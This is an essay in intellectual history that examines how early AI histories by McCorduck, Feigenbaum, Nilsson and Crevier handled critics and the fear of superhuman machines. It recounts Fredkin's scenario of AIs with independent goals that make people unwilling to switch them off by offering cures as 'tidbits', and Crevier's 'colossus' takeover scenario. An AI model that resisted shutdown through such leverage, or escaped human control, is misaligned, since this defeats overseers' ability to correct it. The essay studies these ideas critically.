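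She did not always separate the two objections. In a passage that Dayton Daily News' *Views on artificial intelligence* reprints from the online magazine Edge, she recalls fifty years of public opinion about AI. She describes "it's impossible and can't be done" and "it's horrendous, and will destroy the human race" as extremes that have recently given way to a more sensible view. Her description makes these two predictions sound like moods that people outgrow. But the failure of the prediction that AI was impossible did not refute the prediction that it would be dangerous.

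McCorduck's evidence about motives was mostly guesswork. In her memoir, the Nobel-winning physicist Arno Penzias phones before she is up and tells her for thirty minutes why machines will never think. Unable to get a word in, she wondered whether his religious beliefs were behind the call. He had once told her that a halted train had saved him, as a Jewish child, from Auschwitz, and that he believed God had saved him for something special. She dismisses his arguments as "pseudotechnical or not technical at all" and doesn't repeat any of them.

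McCorduck went further with Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the program behind Doctor and later criticized the field. In 1979 she suggested in print that he had turned to ethics because he could no longer do science. She relied on a remark someone had made to her in confidence, which she took to confirm her own guess, and on the fact that the colleagues whose work he was attacking widely believed it. When he phoned to ask who had told her, she refused to say.

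McCorduck later gave different explanations. Her memoir describes the fury of people who insist that machines don't really think, and she suspects them of defending human superiority. In a short piece for Edge, she remarks that intellectuals who based their identity mainly on their intelligence are now too old to ask the question with any conviction. The Computer History Museum's *Panic and Privilege* (2020) introduces an excerpt in which she says that privileged white men, unlike women and people with less power, are not used to being superseded.

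Each of these explanations could be true of somebody, since many people disliked AI, and not necessarily for the same reason. But she gives no way to tell which one fits which critic, and a critic could do little to prove her wrong.

She does mention a more serious worry in the memoir. Some people ask how machines that don't think like us could share our values. "That could be," she replies, and adds that many humans wouldn't recognize "our" values either. But human disagreement about values doesn't make a powerful machine with still stranger ones any safer. If anything, it makes it harder to decide which values the machine should have.

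### The dream world of *The Fifth Generation*

In the early 1980s, the Japanese government and the country's big electronics firms set out to build computers that could reason and understand language. Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) to alert Americans to the project and to urge the United States to answer with a program on the scale of the moon landing.

They had expected American intellectuals to be eager to shape the new technology. Instead, they wrote, most had no idea what was happening and lived in a "dream world, irresponsible and whimsical". They predicted that those who stayed indifferent would end up in "a quaint museum of the intellect", living on the charity of people who understood the revolution.

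*The Fifth Generation* (1983) attributes the critics' views mainly to ignorance, with some snobbery. It does answer one actual fear, the "gray warnings" that computers would dehumanize people, by saying that this had not happened. That was a fair point about the computers of 1983, but it was less reassuring about later ones. The book also predicts that machines will take over from people the burden of producing the world's future knowledge, and a reader who believed this might well ask what people would still decide.

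Weizenbaum reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He complained that Feigenbaum and McCorduck sorted the arguments against machine intelligence into four categories without naming anyone who had made them or telling readers where to find them. He compared this to someone who wants to build a vehicle that travels at twice the speed of light, makes the objections sound ridiculous, and mentions in passing that Einstein had a long argument against it without saying what it was.

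In this comparison, John von Neumann takes Einstein's place. Feigenbaum and McCorduck claimed that his last published writing was a long argument that computers would never exhibit intelligence. Weizenbaum replied that, as far as he knew, no such document existed. Weizenbaum may have overcorrected, since von Neumann did have late doubts about treating neurons as switches, but those doubts did not go nearly as far as saying that computers would never be intelligent.

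In his review, Weizenbaum also expressed a fear that a better knowledge of computers would not remove. Feigenbaum and McCorduck looked forward to a robot that would keep old people company and never tire of their stories, but Weizenbaum saw it as a machine programmed to lie to them. They also imagined an electronic newspaper that would learn what made its reader angry, and he pointed out that the police might want that information too. He thought the danger was people's willingness to give up "their right and responsibility to determine their own values" for convenience and entertainment.

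Weizenbaum worried about dependence, which doesn't require machines to surpass anyone or escape control. He may have been wrong about where the conveniences would lead, but he taught computer science at MIT and understood what was happening.

### Nilsson's "But Should We?"

Nilsson is much more courteous to critics and quotes them at length. In 1981 he wrote to leading computer scientists for their opinions of AI's achievements, weaknesses and prospects, and he prints the rude replies along with the polite ones. But he treats people who think AI should not be built as onlookers, and he discusses them in a chapter called "Speed Bumps", a title that implies their objections may slow the field but are no reason to stop. The chapter's next topic is the explosive growth of search problems, which defeated many early programs.

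In "But Should We?", Nilsson first lists the critics' objections. Some think machines are unsuited to teaching, counseling or judging. Others oppose their use in war and surveillance, fear unemployment, or think that computers will dehumanize people and reduce human contact. He doesn't list the fear that machines will surpass people or escape their control, although one of the critics he quotes next has that fear.

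Before that, he discusses Weizenbaum's view that computers should not make decisions requiring wisdom. He notes that some people trace this view to Weizenbaum's shock at seeing users mistake his program for a person, and adds that escaping Nazi Germany must have sharpened Weizenbaum's sense of social responsibility. Unlike McCorduck, he then disputes the view. He suspects that Weizenbaum really thought machines could not be wise, and asks why they shouldn't make such decisions if they could judge with all the wisdom and compassion of people. Apart from antisocial uses such as war, he says, the real danger is "the premature use of machines", when people trust a machine with a task before it is competent.

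Then he quotes Lewis Thomas, a physician and essayist who wrote a column for The New England Journal of Medicine. In 1980 Thomas called artificial intelligence the most depressing of all ideas about the future of the human species. He pictured people building computers smarter than themselves, which would then "take over and run the place", at first for the good of humanity and later, perhaps, for the good of the machines. He thought the idea was deeply wrong, maybe even evil. Worst of all, he thought, the machines would be able to want one thing rather than another. He said that if he believed this was inevitable, he would spend all his days in protest.

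Nilsson introduces Thomas as someone who "recoiled". After quoting Thomas, he adds only that several other authors have warned about the inappropriate use of computers. The table matches each part of Thomas's worry with the closest thing to an answer in these pages.

| Thomas's worry | Nilsson's nearest answer |
|---|---|
| Machines will be smarter than people | He hopes to see machines that match the human brain, and says nothing here about their going beyond it |
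| They will run the world for our good | His question to Weizenbaum: if they were wise and compassionate, why shouldn't they? |
| They may come to run it for their own good | None |
| They will have wants of their own and the means to satisfy them | None |
| The prospect is evil and hideous | A flat denial, a few pages later |

The question about wise machines has some merit, because to answer it Thomas would have to say what would be wrong with good government by a machine. He could answer that people might want to govern themselves even if somebody else would do it better. But the question assumes that the machines are wise and compassionate, so it doesn't apply to machines that pursue their own betterment.

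Premature use doesn't cover that case either. The machines in Thomas's column make accurate predictions and flawless plans, and he fears them because they are competent. Waiting until a machine was fully able to do the job, as Nilsson advised, would have reduced the danger Nilsson had in mind. It would not have reassured Thomas, and might have made things worse, because the danger he feared grows as machines improve.

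Nilsson spends longer on Theodore Roszak, a social thinker who called himself a neo-Luddite. In *The Cult of Information*, Roszak argued that computers can't think and that people fooled into believing otherwise will give computers work that requires thought. Nilsson recommends him to readers and calls this concern legitimate, because AI can't yet do every task people might try to give it. Roszak also argued that thinking machines are impossible in principle because AI rests on false metaphysical assumptions. Nilsson disagrees, because the only such assumption he can find is that the brain is a kind of machine, and he knows of no credible evidence against it.

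Nilsson handles Roszak's criticism well. He separates the claims, accepts one, rejects the other and explains why. But he argues only with Roszak, who thinks machines will always be too stupid, and not with Thomas, who fears they will be too clever. Nilsson is confident that the brain is a machine and that people ought to be able to build something like it. If he is right, what Thomas fears is if anything more likely. Nilsson returns to machines of superhuman intelligence some 250 pages later.

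He last addresses these critics at the end of the following section, where he regrets that concern for respectability has driven researchers away from human-level AI toward mere aids to human thought. Building a machine with the abilities of the human brain, he writes, would be a great feat of science and "well worth the risk". He denies that it would be an "obscenity", "evil" or "hideous", words recognizably drawn from Weizenbaum and Thomas, and he says nothing rules it out in principle. But the only risk he mentions in that paragraph is that AI researchers might lose their respectability. If he also meant the risk that machines might take over, he doesn't say how large he thinks it is or why it is worth running.

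### The argument from critics' motives

None of these authors spells out an argument that the critics' motives settle the matter. Written out in full, it would go like this:

1. People fear AI because it wounds their pride in human intelligence, or because they don't understand it.
2. A fear that comes from pride or ignorance gives nobody else a reason to be afraid.
3. So nobody needs to answer it.

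The first premise covers a great many people, and McCorduck knew some who don't fit it. In the summer of 1976 she met Konrad Zuse, who told her that AI was "playing with fire". Zuse had completed a working program-controlled computer in 1941, so he almost certainly understood computers. Thomas doesn't fit well either. McCorduck credits him and the astronomer Carl Sagan with using the phrase "human chauvinism" for the exaltation of our own species, and someone who had complained about human vanity is unlikely to have dreaded AI merely because it offended his own.

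Even if the first premise were true of every critic, the second would still fail, because the cause of a belief doesn't settle whether the belief is true. If a man reports his neighbor to the fire department for dangerous wiring out of spite, the inspector still has to look at the wires. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy.

A critic's motives matter when he offers only his word. An inspector who has had ten false reports of bad wiring from the same man may reasonably visit other houses first. But discounting the man's word only removes one reason to think the wiring is bad, and doesn't show that it is safe.

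Thomas was no authority on computers, and in the passages Nilsson quotes he expresses dismay more than he argues. But he attributed the prediction to others, writing that a machine with plans and wishes was what "the artificial intelligence people are talking about". His psychology has no bearing on whether they were right.

### Cultural history, and the builders' own motives

McCorduck has a good defense. She subtitled her book "A Personal Inquiry", and part of her subject was how people reacted to the idea of a thinking machine. The reactions were heated. More than thirty publishers rejected the book. In 1975 a committee reporting to the National Science Foundation on progress in computer science planned to leave AI out, until the computer scientist Donald Knuth insisted on including it. Some of her colleagues in the English department said she had "sold out to the machines". Anyone writing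 a cultural history of AI would want to know why people felt so strongly, and pride may well be part of the answer. She also did not rely on diagnosis alone, since she reviewed Weizenbaum's book and the responses to it in her chapter on morality.

This defense is much weaker for *The Fifth Generation*, because Feigenbaum and McCorduck were asking for a national program, and people who want public money for a project should answer its opponents.

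The critics explained the builders in much the same way. Nilsson quotes Weizenbaum on the "most grandiose fantasy" behind AI, a robot that would have a childhood and eventually contemplate the whole domain of human thought. Taube thought that the makers of thinking machines, unlike forgers of paintings, had fooled themselves. The Christianity Today reviewer who called McCorduck a cheerleader also described her as "deliriously happy". In The New York Review of Books, Weizenbaum opened by suggesting that Goebbels might have said one of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's sentences, and later compared people like them to children running toward the beach. The essay *A Homily on a Simile* complains that AI enthusiasts make "uselessly ad hominem" remarks about their opponents' religion and greed to be more than machines, but the opponents made many such remarks too.

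Weizenbaum also pointed out that Feigenbaum had cofounded two companies that sold AI software. Readers can check this, so it is better evidence than a guess about somebody's pride. It is a reason to examine Feigenbaum's claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false, just as McCorduck's guess about Penzias doesn't show that machines can think.

An author can speculate about what drives critics and still answer their arguments. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that many of the furious attempts to prove machines inferior seemed to come from sheer incredulity. *Why does AI make you so angry?* notes that this remark appears in a chapter of some 20,000 words in which he replies to the critics' arguments.

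## McCorduck on machines that outgrow their makers, 1979 to 2019

McCorduck attributed most people's fear of AI to not understanding computers, but that could hardly explain the fears of Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT. In an interview published in her 1979 history, he said he expected machines to outgrow their makers very quickly and to have goals of their own, and he did not think anyone would be able to switch them off. McCorduck wrote about AI for another forty years, and by the end of that time journalists and academic philosophers were discussing ideas like his.

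### "The Tensions of Choice"

The last of the five parts of *Machines who think*, "The Tensions of Choice", starts on page 305 and fills 54 of the book's 358 pages of text. It opens with "Can a Made-Up Mind Be Moral?", where McCorduck reviews Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the second chapter, "Forging the Gods", she appraises what she considers the field's central scientific claim, that AI demonstrates how a physical system can embody symbols. She thinks this could do for our understanding of the mind what the theory of evolution did for biology. She also speculates about where the field might go next.

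The title "Forging the Gods" is grander than the founders' aims. In *Pamela McCorduck*, a 2019 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, the host asked her whether the founders had craved to create something greater than themselves, and she didn't think so. She said Newell and Simon wanted to simulate aspects of human thinking, while Minsky and McCarthy just thought the work was "a really cool thing to do".

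In the same interview she called her final chapter "very wishy washy" and said that when she finished the book, she didn't know whether the field would succeed. Because she was unsure whether machines would ever think, she had no pressing need to decide what to do about machines that think better than people, which Fredkin was certain were coming.

### Fredkin's warning

Fredkin asked McCorduck to imagine two artificial intelligences, Sam and George, who stand next to each other so that they can exchange information as fast as possible. A person walks up, knocks on Sam and asks what they are talking about. Sam can only answer "Things in general", because in the time it takes to ask the question he has probably said more to George than all the people who ever lived have said. Fredkin expected machines and people to hardly communicate, unless the machines condescended to talk about something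 that interested us.

This story helps make sense of his remark that mature AIs would find people dull and might keep them as pets. Sam is so much faster than people that talking with one would mostly mean waiting, though he has nothing against them.

Fredkin did not think people could stay in charge of such machines. He said that whatever anyone did, artificial intelligences with independent goals would eventually exist. He allowed that there might be a way to postpone or even avoid this, but he didn't know. He thought it very hard to keep a machine as your slave when it is a million times smarter than you.

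Fredkin also expected little warning. Once AIs started getting smart, he said, they would cover in hours what had taken human societies tens of thousands of years. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, had published a similar idea in 1965 under the name *intelligence explosion*. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. Fredkin thought this speed had political consequences. He told people who worried about the United States taking over the world to worry about a university department, because if the rapid advance happened at Stanford, the AI laboratory there might suddenly have immense power.

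A big laboratory might not even be necessary. Fredkin said that five dollars now bought a better machine than five million dollars had bought twenty years earlier, an improvement of about one doubling every year. Before long a boy with a paper route could save up for the hardware in a month, and some mad genius, perhaps a kid working alone, could develop AI in private by building on others' work. Fredkin saw no practical way to license computers. He thought prevention might work only if the whole world suddenly made any use of electricity a capital offense. He said that what Weizenbaum wanted amounted to stopping time.

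Fredkin argued that people could not rely on pulling the plug, because a machine that smart could act in ways that guaranteed nobody would be willing to do it, whatever its real motives. It could toss us a few tidbits, he said, like the cure for this and that. People could not tell from the cures whether the machine wished them well or only needed them to leave it running.

Fredkin wanted to build AI anyway, but carefully. He argued that somebody somewhere would build it, so his colleagues couldn't decide not to work on it. The Russians were working on it "like crazy" because they too could see what it would mean to be first, not because they were evil. He thought the only reasonable course was to work in a way that promised to be best for all of society. He also thought society needed some means of protecting itself, and he admitted that this meant using AI to protect people from AI. If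 a mad scientist were building an AI in the mountains of Ecuador, he argued, only another AI could find him.

The remedy addresses only part of the warning, the danger that a mad genius will misuse the machines. But if AIs will have independent goals no matter what we do, a public-spirited laboratory could lose control of its machine just as the mad genius could, and it would not learn how to choose the machine's goals by getting there first. His argument against stopping has another weakness, which he came close to stating himself when he mentioned the Russians. Everyone in a race can say that somebody else will do it if they don't, and nobody will slow down as long as they all say so.

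Fredkin was also the anonymous donor who paid for McCorduck's interviews. The money came from the man sounding the alarm, though readers usually suspect that money from the field a book describes has bought some reassurance.

### What the others told her

Fredkin told McCorduck, "I can't persuade anyone else in the field to worry this way." His colleagues got annoyed when he brought the subject up. Some said he was right but that it would be "a great disservice to the world to mention all this". Others told him to wait until it was more obvious that there would be artificial intelligences, but he thought that would be too late.

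This is hearsay from one man who names nobody, and people sometimes say "you're right" just to end a tiresome conversation. If he reported them accurately, though, his account would explain why Newell's list of every issue the field had argued over has no entry for machines outgrowing people. Researchers who found the subject embarrassing, or thought it harmful to raise, would not have argued about it in public, so Newell would have had no dispute to record.

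Fredkin said his colleague John McCarthy's solution was to ask an artificial intelligence what we should do. Fredkin objected that this presumes the good guys have one first. His own remark about tidbits suggests another objection, that a machine with its own goals might give advice that served those goals, and the people asking might not be able to tell.

McCarthy thought AI would greatly benefit people, and according to McCorduck he had a technological answer to every technological objection. He blamed people's expectation of the worst on what he called the literary problem, which he explained to her several times. Stories conventionally have a hero and a villain, and in most stories about AI the human is the hero and the machine is the villain. On the Lex Fridman Podcast she recalled thinking that he was right, and gave *R.U.R.* as an example. She then made an exception for *Frankenstein*,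 whose creature becomes a monster only after people deny him love and drive him away. McCarthy may well have been right about the conventions of fiction, but Sam and George aren't villains, because they are absorbed in talking to each other and wish no one harm.

Marvin Minsky's view was closer to Fredkin's. In reply to people who said researchers should be solving poverty and famine instead of working on AI, he told McCorduck that a certain number of people should worry about whether AI would some day be a huge disaster or one of the best events in the universe. His point was that most people will work on the problems everyone can see, so a person who prepares for a disaster decades away might be the only one able to help when it comes.

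Minsky did not say how likely he thought the disaster was, and he gave the happy outcome equal emphasis. But he was one of the four men McCorduck considered the founders of the field, and in her 1979 book he told her that the danger deserved some people's full attention. The passage is evidence against the claim that the insider histories left the fear to poets and novelists.

Oliver Selfridge, who had also been at the Dartmouth meeting, gave a much lighter answer when McCorduck asked him about machines as a substitute for humans. "Will the machine substitute me for myself?" he said. "Of course not." His joke relies on the fact that nobody else can be Selfridge, but an employer could still replace him with a machine that did his job.

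Simon, the founder she knew best, seems to have said the least to her about any of this. He used to stop by her house after work for a glass of sherry, and they would talk for an hour or two. When asked what he had been thinking about AI in those years, she said that they hadn't talked about it much, and that they had talked about Proust, languages, music and painting.

### An optimist's confessions, 1984 to 2004

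The Christianity Today reviewer who called McCorduck a cheerleader in 1984 also complained that Weizenbaum, unlike her, had at least raised some crucial questions. This was unfair, because she had asked in print whether AI ought to exist and had devoted pages to a man who thought it might escape everyone's control.

The reviewer was right about her mood. A year later McCorduck gave *The Universal Machine* the subtitle "Confessions of a Technological Optimist". The cover describes the computer as an inevitable invention and "an instrument to give us heart", because it liberates and magnifies our intelligence. This leaves little room for Fredkin's fear, since an instrument that magnifies its owner's intelligence has no goals apart from the owner's. Someone who thinks of a computer this way might worry about who owns it, or about people becoming dependent on it, but is unlikely to worry about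 losing control of it.

In a later comment for Edge, McCorduck wrote that whether machines can think was a burning question through the sixties, the seventies and even the eighties, until the answer was "Of course". She wrote that a less emotionally fraught question then replaced it, that of how to make machines think smarter, better and deeper.

Fredkin thought that was the fraught question. As long as people believed that machines would never think, trying to make them think more deeply could only waste money. Such attempts become dangerous, if they ever do, once they start to work. McCorduck seems to have felt that the answer "Of course" settled the matter.

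The second edition of her history, *Machines who think*, came out in 2004. On her web page about it, *The Edge of Chaos*, she writes that "a 25-year-old book about science has some explaining to do". She does this in an afterword, listed in the table of contents as "The Following Quarter-Century of Artificial Intelligence". She reprinted the original text unchanged, including Fredkin's warnings, for readers who now had the World Wide Web.

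The afterword brought the story up to date and was largely about AI's acceptance. The publisher's description of *Machines who think* says the afterword covers both the scientific and the public faces of AI and shows how a slightly dubious fringe science moved to a central place in everyday life. It calls the tradition behind AI "glorious", "often amusing" and "sometimes alarming", but mentions no new danger. McCorduck quoted a sentence from a Scientific American review which said that AI's "enormous, if stealthy, influence" confirmed many of the wonders she had predicted. That sentence did not mention her warnings. Blurbs are weak evidence of an author's beliefs, but nothing in these suggests that McCorduck had changed her mind about Fredkin's fears or wanted the new edition to be known for them.

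### "We could fail"

In 2015 Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. McCorduck (2015), in *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, replied that such machines would probably exceed human intelligence in speed, breadth and depth, and already had in many ways. She now made this prediction herself instead of attributing it to novelists or to Fredkin. She added that no science of such magnitude arrives "without disadvantages, even perils", and that recognizing, measuring and meeting them would be an enormous task.

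McCorduck said little about the perils themselves. She wondered how people without jobs would pay for the products of robot factories, but otherwise she moved straight on to who was dealing with the problem. She pointed to AI100, a Stanford project conceived by the AI researcher Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary, which he funded for a century. Scientists would work there with philosophers, ethicists and legal scholars to study the effects of AI. She was pleased that the task had gone to "those who best understand AI's potential and limits", contrary to what people might gather from the headlines.

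Fredkin's colleagues had found the subject embarrassing, and now one of the field's leading scientists was paying for a hundred years of discussion about it. The profession's attitude had changed a great deal, but it is harder to say whether this made anyone safer. A study can identify a danger without having the power to stop anybody, and a hundred-year schedule suits dangers that come slowly, while Fredkin had been talking about a matter of hours.

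One of McCorduck's pictures of the future was P. G. Wodehouse's perfect valet, Jeeves, patiently looking after his dim employer, Bertie Wooster. "This is possible, certainly desirable," she wrote. The picture is charming but an odd choice, because Jeeves is generally in control in the stories. He steers Bertie away from engagements and unsuitable clothes, often by schemes Bertie learns about afterwards, and Bertie is usually better off. McCorduck did not mention this. In 1977 she had told AI researchers about Asimov's story in which benevolent Machines run the world, and couldn't decide whether it was optimistic or pessimistic, a doubt that could also apply to Jeeves.

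Her essay ends with the words "We're trying. We could fail." Just before that, she wrote that people had always begged gods to save them from nature, from each other and from themselves, and were finally ready to call on their own enhanced minds instead. These lines suggest she also meant that people might fail to save themselves, and that AI is part of the attempt. A reader familiar with the newspapers of 2015 might take the ending as a warning that AI could escape our control.

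A few paragraphs earlier, she had also described AI as "a new mind, to live side by side with ours". An AI that was our own mind enhanced would want what we want, and there would be nobody else to control, but if she meant a separate mind, Fredkin's question about its goals still applies.

### Misgivings, grave and otherwise

In the first chapter of her memoir, McCorduck writes that her long involvement with AI led her to a "relatively serene and optimistic understanding, along with some grave misgivings". Most of the misgivings she names concern things people were already doing with AI when she wrote. Algorithms were reinforcing the bigotry in the data they learned from, companies were collecting and selling records of people's behavior, and bots were spreading lies on social media. She also mentions, without giving an example, "applications whose unforeseeable consequences could be catastrophic".

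Her later chapter on the male gaze gives more detail. Mary Shaw, a software expert at Carnegie Mellon, tells her that self-driving cars are moving too quickly from expert supervisors to ordinary drivers, and then to no supervision at all. One such car had killed a woman pushing a bicycle with shopping bags hanging from its handles, a sight nobody had anticipated. McCorduck asks who will get a warning when a system's learning takes it in a harmful direction. She quotes the programmer Ellen Ullman, who says that when algorithms create new algorithms, the result gets further and further from human agency.

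This is loss of control, but it is closer to the sorcerer's apprentice's broom than to Sam and George. The car harmed her because its makers failed to foresee something, not because it had outgrown them, and a more intelligent car might not have harmed her.

McCorduck is more relaxed about machines that do outgrow people. She writes that the *singularity* had begun to look "like maybe more than science fiction". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave that name to the point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast to foresee. In a footnote she traces the word further back, to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In a 1958 tribute to von Neumann, Ulam recalled discussing with him the accelerating progress of technology in general and some "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Von Neumann's part in the word's history is surprising,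 because McCorduck's 1979 book presents him as the pioneer who thought computers would never be able to think.

The sentence about the singularity follows a list of recent events. In one week of May 2018, Carnegie Mellon announced an undergraduate degree in AI, the White House met with big companies, the head of Google spoke about responsibility, and The New Yorker asked whether the perils of AI exceeded its promise. A little later she notes with approval that philosophers had at last begun to take the subject seriously. David Chalmers had set out reasonable scenarios for the singularity in 2010. Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, had concluded that learning to control AI was the essential human task of the century. She had also been impressed by IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and by DeepMind's game-playing programs. But a university degree and a magazine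 article show that people take an idea seriously, not that it is true.

McCorduck distances herself from Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI by around 2029 and a billionfold multiplication of our civilization's intelligence by 2045. She says he was a professional futurist whose job was to be provocative. In the interview that year, she rejected the idea of a single moment when machines become smarter than people and the game is over, saying that machines had been smarter in some ways since someone invented the adding machine.

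This argument has some merit. McCorduck describes people as "living in the exponential" of AI, a phrase she took from the computer scientist Larry Birnbaum, and an exponential curve has no special point. A quantity that doubles every year doubles in the year it passes the human level just as it did the year before. But the absence of a dramatic moment doesn't mean there will be plenty of time. At one doubling a year, a machine that equaled people in some measurable ability would be about a thousand times better after ten years and a million times better after twenty, which is Fredkin's number. Nobody knows whether intelligence can be measured like this, as McCorduck would have pointed out. Adding machines also can't make plans, and the dispute is about machines that can. Machines could beat people at arithmetic for centuries before one beats them at planning.

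In the chapter, McCorduck includes only the mildest of Fredkin's ideas, his remark about pets. She compares it with Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which bored AIs leave rather than revolt or conquer anyone, and the humans miss them. She doesn't mention the plug, the tidbits or the goals in this passage, so a reader who met Fredkin only here would know only an amusing idea of his.

McCorduck gives several reasons for her calm. She looks forward to having smarter minds around because she has always had them around in the form of other humans, and she doesn't much worry that machines will want her niche. She thinks humans will endure, "but possibly not as the dominant species", and that our non-biological descendants might someday hold that position. The scary scenarios also sound to her as if humans had no agency, when they were already using it.

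Living among brilliant people is pleasant, but it is a poor guide to Sam and George. Simon was cleverer than most of his neighbors in Pittsburgh, but he liked sherry, as many people do, and he couldn't have a thousand years of conversation in an afternoon.

The point about the niche is better, though McCorduck immediately notes that it assumes the planet doesn't end up like the one in Bostrom's scenario, where solar panels cover everything to power the ruling AI. That AI needs the space, whatever niche anyone occupies. Her only reply is that people have agency, which is true and will be enough if they use it in time. Fredkin worried that they would keep postponing the decision until a machine could stop them from pulling the plug.

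### The same advice, forty years later

When the host of the Lex Fridman Podcast asked McCorduck about the existential threats that worried people like Elon Musk, she repeated her diagnosis of privileged men. She now called it the male gaze, a film-criticism term for telling stories from a male point of view, with women as objects. Her own source, Fredkin, undermines this diagnosis, because he worried about the same thing in the 1970s and thought stopping was the one thing nobody could do.

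McCorduck then supposed that the machines do have agency. "Well, let's wait and see what happens," she said. She asked whether people could give them ethics or a sense of empathy. Those are sensible questions, and if machines improve slowly there will be chances to try out the answers. But Fredkin's colleagues had also recommended waiting, and he had told her why he thought it was bad advice. Waiting makes sense if you expect years of visible misbehavior before the first serious danger, but not if you expect only a few hours.

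Talking about *Frankenstein* in the interview, McCorduck said that people have "good reason to fear" such creations because they can get out of hand. She later said her one worry was something nobody could anticipate, something "out of left field". When the host wondered whether people might mistreat machines that were different from them, she thought that what AI had to offer would win people over. Fredkin had made roughly the same prediction when he talked about tidbits, and he saw it as the reason nobody would turn the machines off.

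| | Fredkin in the 1979 book | McCorduck in 2015 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Surpassing | Certain, and very fast once it starts | Likely and partly here already, with no single turning point |
| Goals of the machines | Independent, whatever people do | Open, and perhaps people can give them ethics |
| Keeping control | Pulling the plug won't work | People have agency and are using it |
| Whom to worry about | A lone genius, or whichever laboratory gets there first | Big technology companies and the people who write their algorithms |
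| What to do | Build it for the good of all society | Long-term study, diverse teams, training in ethics and safety |

Judging by her own accounts, McCorduck's estimate of the danger from machines that outgrow people changed very little. She writes in the memoir that she has been comfortable with such ideas "for a long time". One reason may be that she had hoped for the machines others dreaded. She told the podcast's host that she had wanted AI to succeed, without knowing it, because she was so tired of hearing that intelligence resided inside the male cranium. A machine that outdid the cleverest men she knew would have been good news to her. Her view of depending on machines was just as steady. She said the robot companion for old people in *The Fifth Generation*, which had so appalled Weizenbaum, began as a joke she made up for a talk to college students. But when the host asked whether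 such a robot would be a good thing, she answered "Absolutely". She was nearly eighty by then, and added only that it should roll itself into a corner and shut up when she wanted it to.

The dangers she took seriously did change. In the memoir she admits she had imagined AI would be free of sexism and other bigotries, and she was bitterly disappointed to find it wasn't. She now writes angrily about Google, Facebook and "unaccountable algorithms". She had once believed that more intelligence was like more virtue. In the interview she said that in a way she still did, but that there were many kinds of intelligence and machines would need them all. Her new worries came more from Silicon Valley than from Fredkin, and were about human misuse and machines that did badly what people had asked of them.

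The old fear had also drawn more scholarly attention by 2019. In 1979 McCorduck could cite only one worried man, whose colleagues wished he would be quiet, and Minsky's remark that somebody ought to be thinking about it. Forty years later she could cite Chalmers, Bostrom and an endowed project at Stanford. She writes that she had spent much of her life pulling on the sleeves of serious thinkers to tell them that AI could be important, so even the articles she found ridiculous gave her some satisfaction, because the handwringing "said that people were at last taking AI seriously".

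## The closing chapters of Crevier and Nilsson

McCorduck's best evidence about the fear of machines came from other people, chiefly Fredkin. Crevier and Nilsson each discussed the subject themselves in the last chapter of their histories, and treated machines beyond human control as a real possibility. These chapters count against the view that insider historians confine the fear to old legends like the golem.

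### Crevier's three futures

Crevier's history came out in 1993, when AI had disappointed many of its customers. Xcon, a well-known program, configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Its store of knowledge became very expensive to update, and people at the company joked that Xcon had replaced 75 employees and needed 150 to maintain it. Hilary Burton, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, repeats the joke in a short review of Crevier's book that the bookseller Fishpond reprints. She reports that Crevier ends by asking whether we are creating the next species of intelligent life on Earth, and that he considers the answer a major concern of the twenty-first century.

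Crevier didn't think people would have to wait very long for the next intelligent species, even though a program with 150 attendants doesn't look much like one. According to the Publishers Weekly reviewer, he expected computers to reason with common sense by about 2020, twenty-seven years after his book appeared. Most of his readers could expect to live to see it, so he could hardly reassure them that only their great-grandchildren would face the problem.

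The final chapter is about what might happen after that. Perry (2009) describes three scenarios in *The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book for Cryonics Magazine.

| Scenario | What the machines do | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus | Take over the planet | They depend on the machines completely, like laboratory animals, or the machines eliminate them |
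| Big brother | Invade privacy and restrict how people live | They survive with much less freedom |
| Blissful | Bring benefits that outweigh the harm | They may become immortal and godlike, with the help of brain implants or by uploading their minds to computers |

Two of these names come from fiction. Big Brother is George Orwell's, and "colossus" presumably refers to D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus* or its film adaptation. In that story, an American defense computer contacts its Soviet counterpart, and the two soon exchange information that their makers can't follow. The pair resembles Sam and George. Crevier used the names as labels for things he thought possible, and he may have chosen them because his readers would recognize them, though McCarthy might have taken them as proof of his literary problem.

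In the colossus scenario, machines both surpass people and escape their control. It is also grimmer than Fredkin's remark about pets, since people keep laboratory animals for what they can learn from them. The Los Angeles Times, which named the book a finalist for its science and technology prize, wrote of machines that "will eventually excel us in intelligence" and that nobody will be able to switch off. Fredkin had told McCorduck much the same in the 1970s. The prize notice is too short to show how Crevier argued his case, but it does show that he wrote about machines people can't stop as well as machines cleverer than people.

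The big brother scenario is harder to classify because it depends on who is watching. It is human misuse if a government uses the machines to spy on people, who might be able to vote that government out. If the machines themselves decide what people may do, it is a milder form of the colossus scenario, and an election would not help. Perry describes the AIs themselves as invading privacy, although in Orwell's novel a political party does it.

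In the blissful scenario, the question of control seems to go away because people become as capable as the machines. But this works only if implants and uploading arrive before anything like the colossus. Even then, a person who didn't want an implant would have to live among much cleverer people and hope that they wished him well.

According to Perry, Crevier cautiously avoids choosing among these futures and leaves open the possibility that AI never fulfills its promise, but his sympathies are clearly with the optimists. In Perry's summary, AI will bring untold benefits "if handled correctly", though Perry doesn't explain what correct handling would be.

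Perry wrote for readers who hope that future doctors will revive their frozen bodies, so he may have given the immortality more emphasis than Crevier did. But the Publishers Weekly reviewer, who had no such interest, also thought Crevier made light of an intelligence greater than our own, and even wrote that Crevier set aside the implications of his prediction for 2020. That claim is hard to reconcile with a chapter of scenarios that includes the elimination of humanity, unless the reviewer was thinking of the rest of the book, which is mostly about researchers and their programs.

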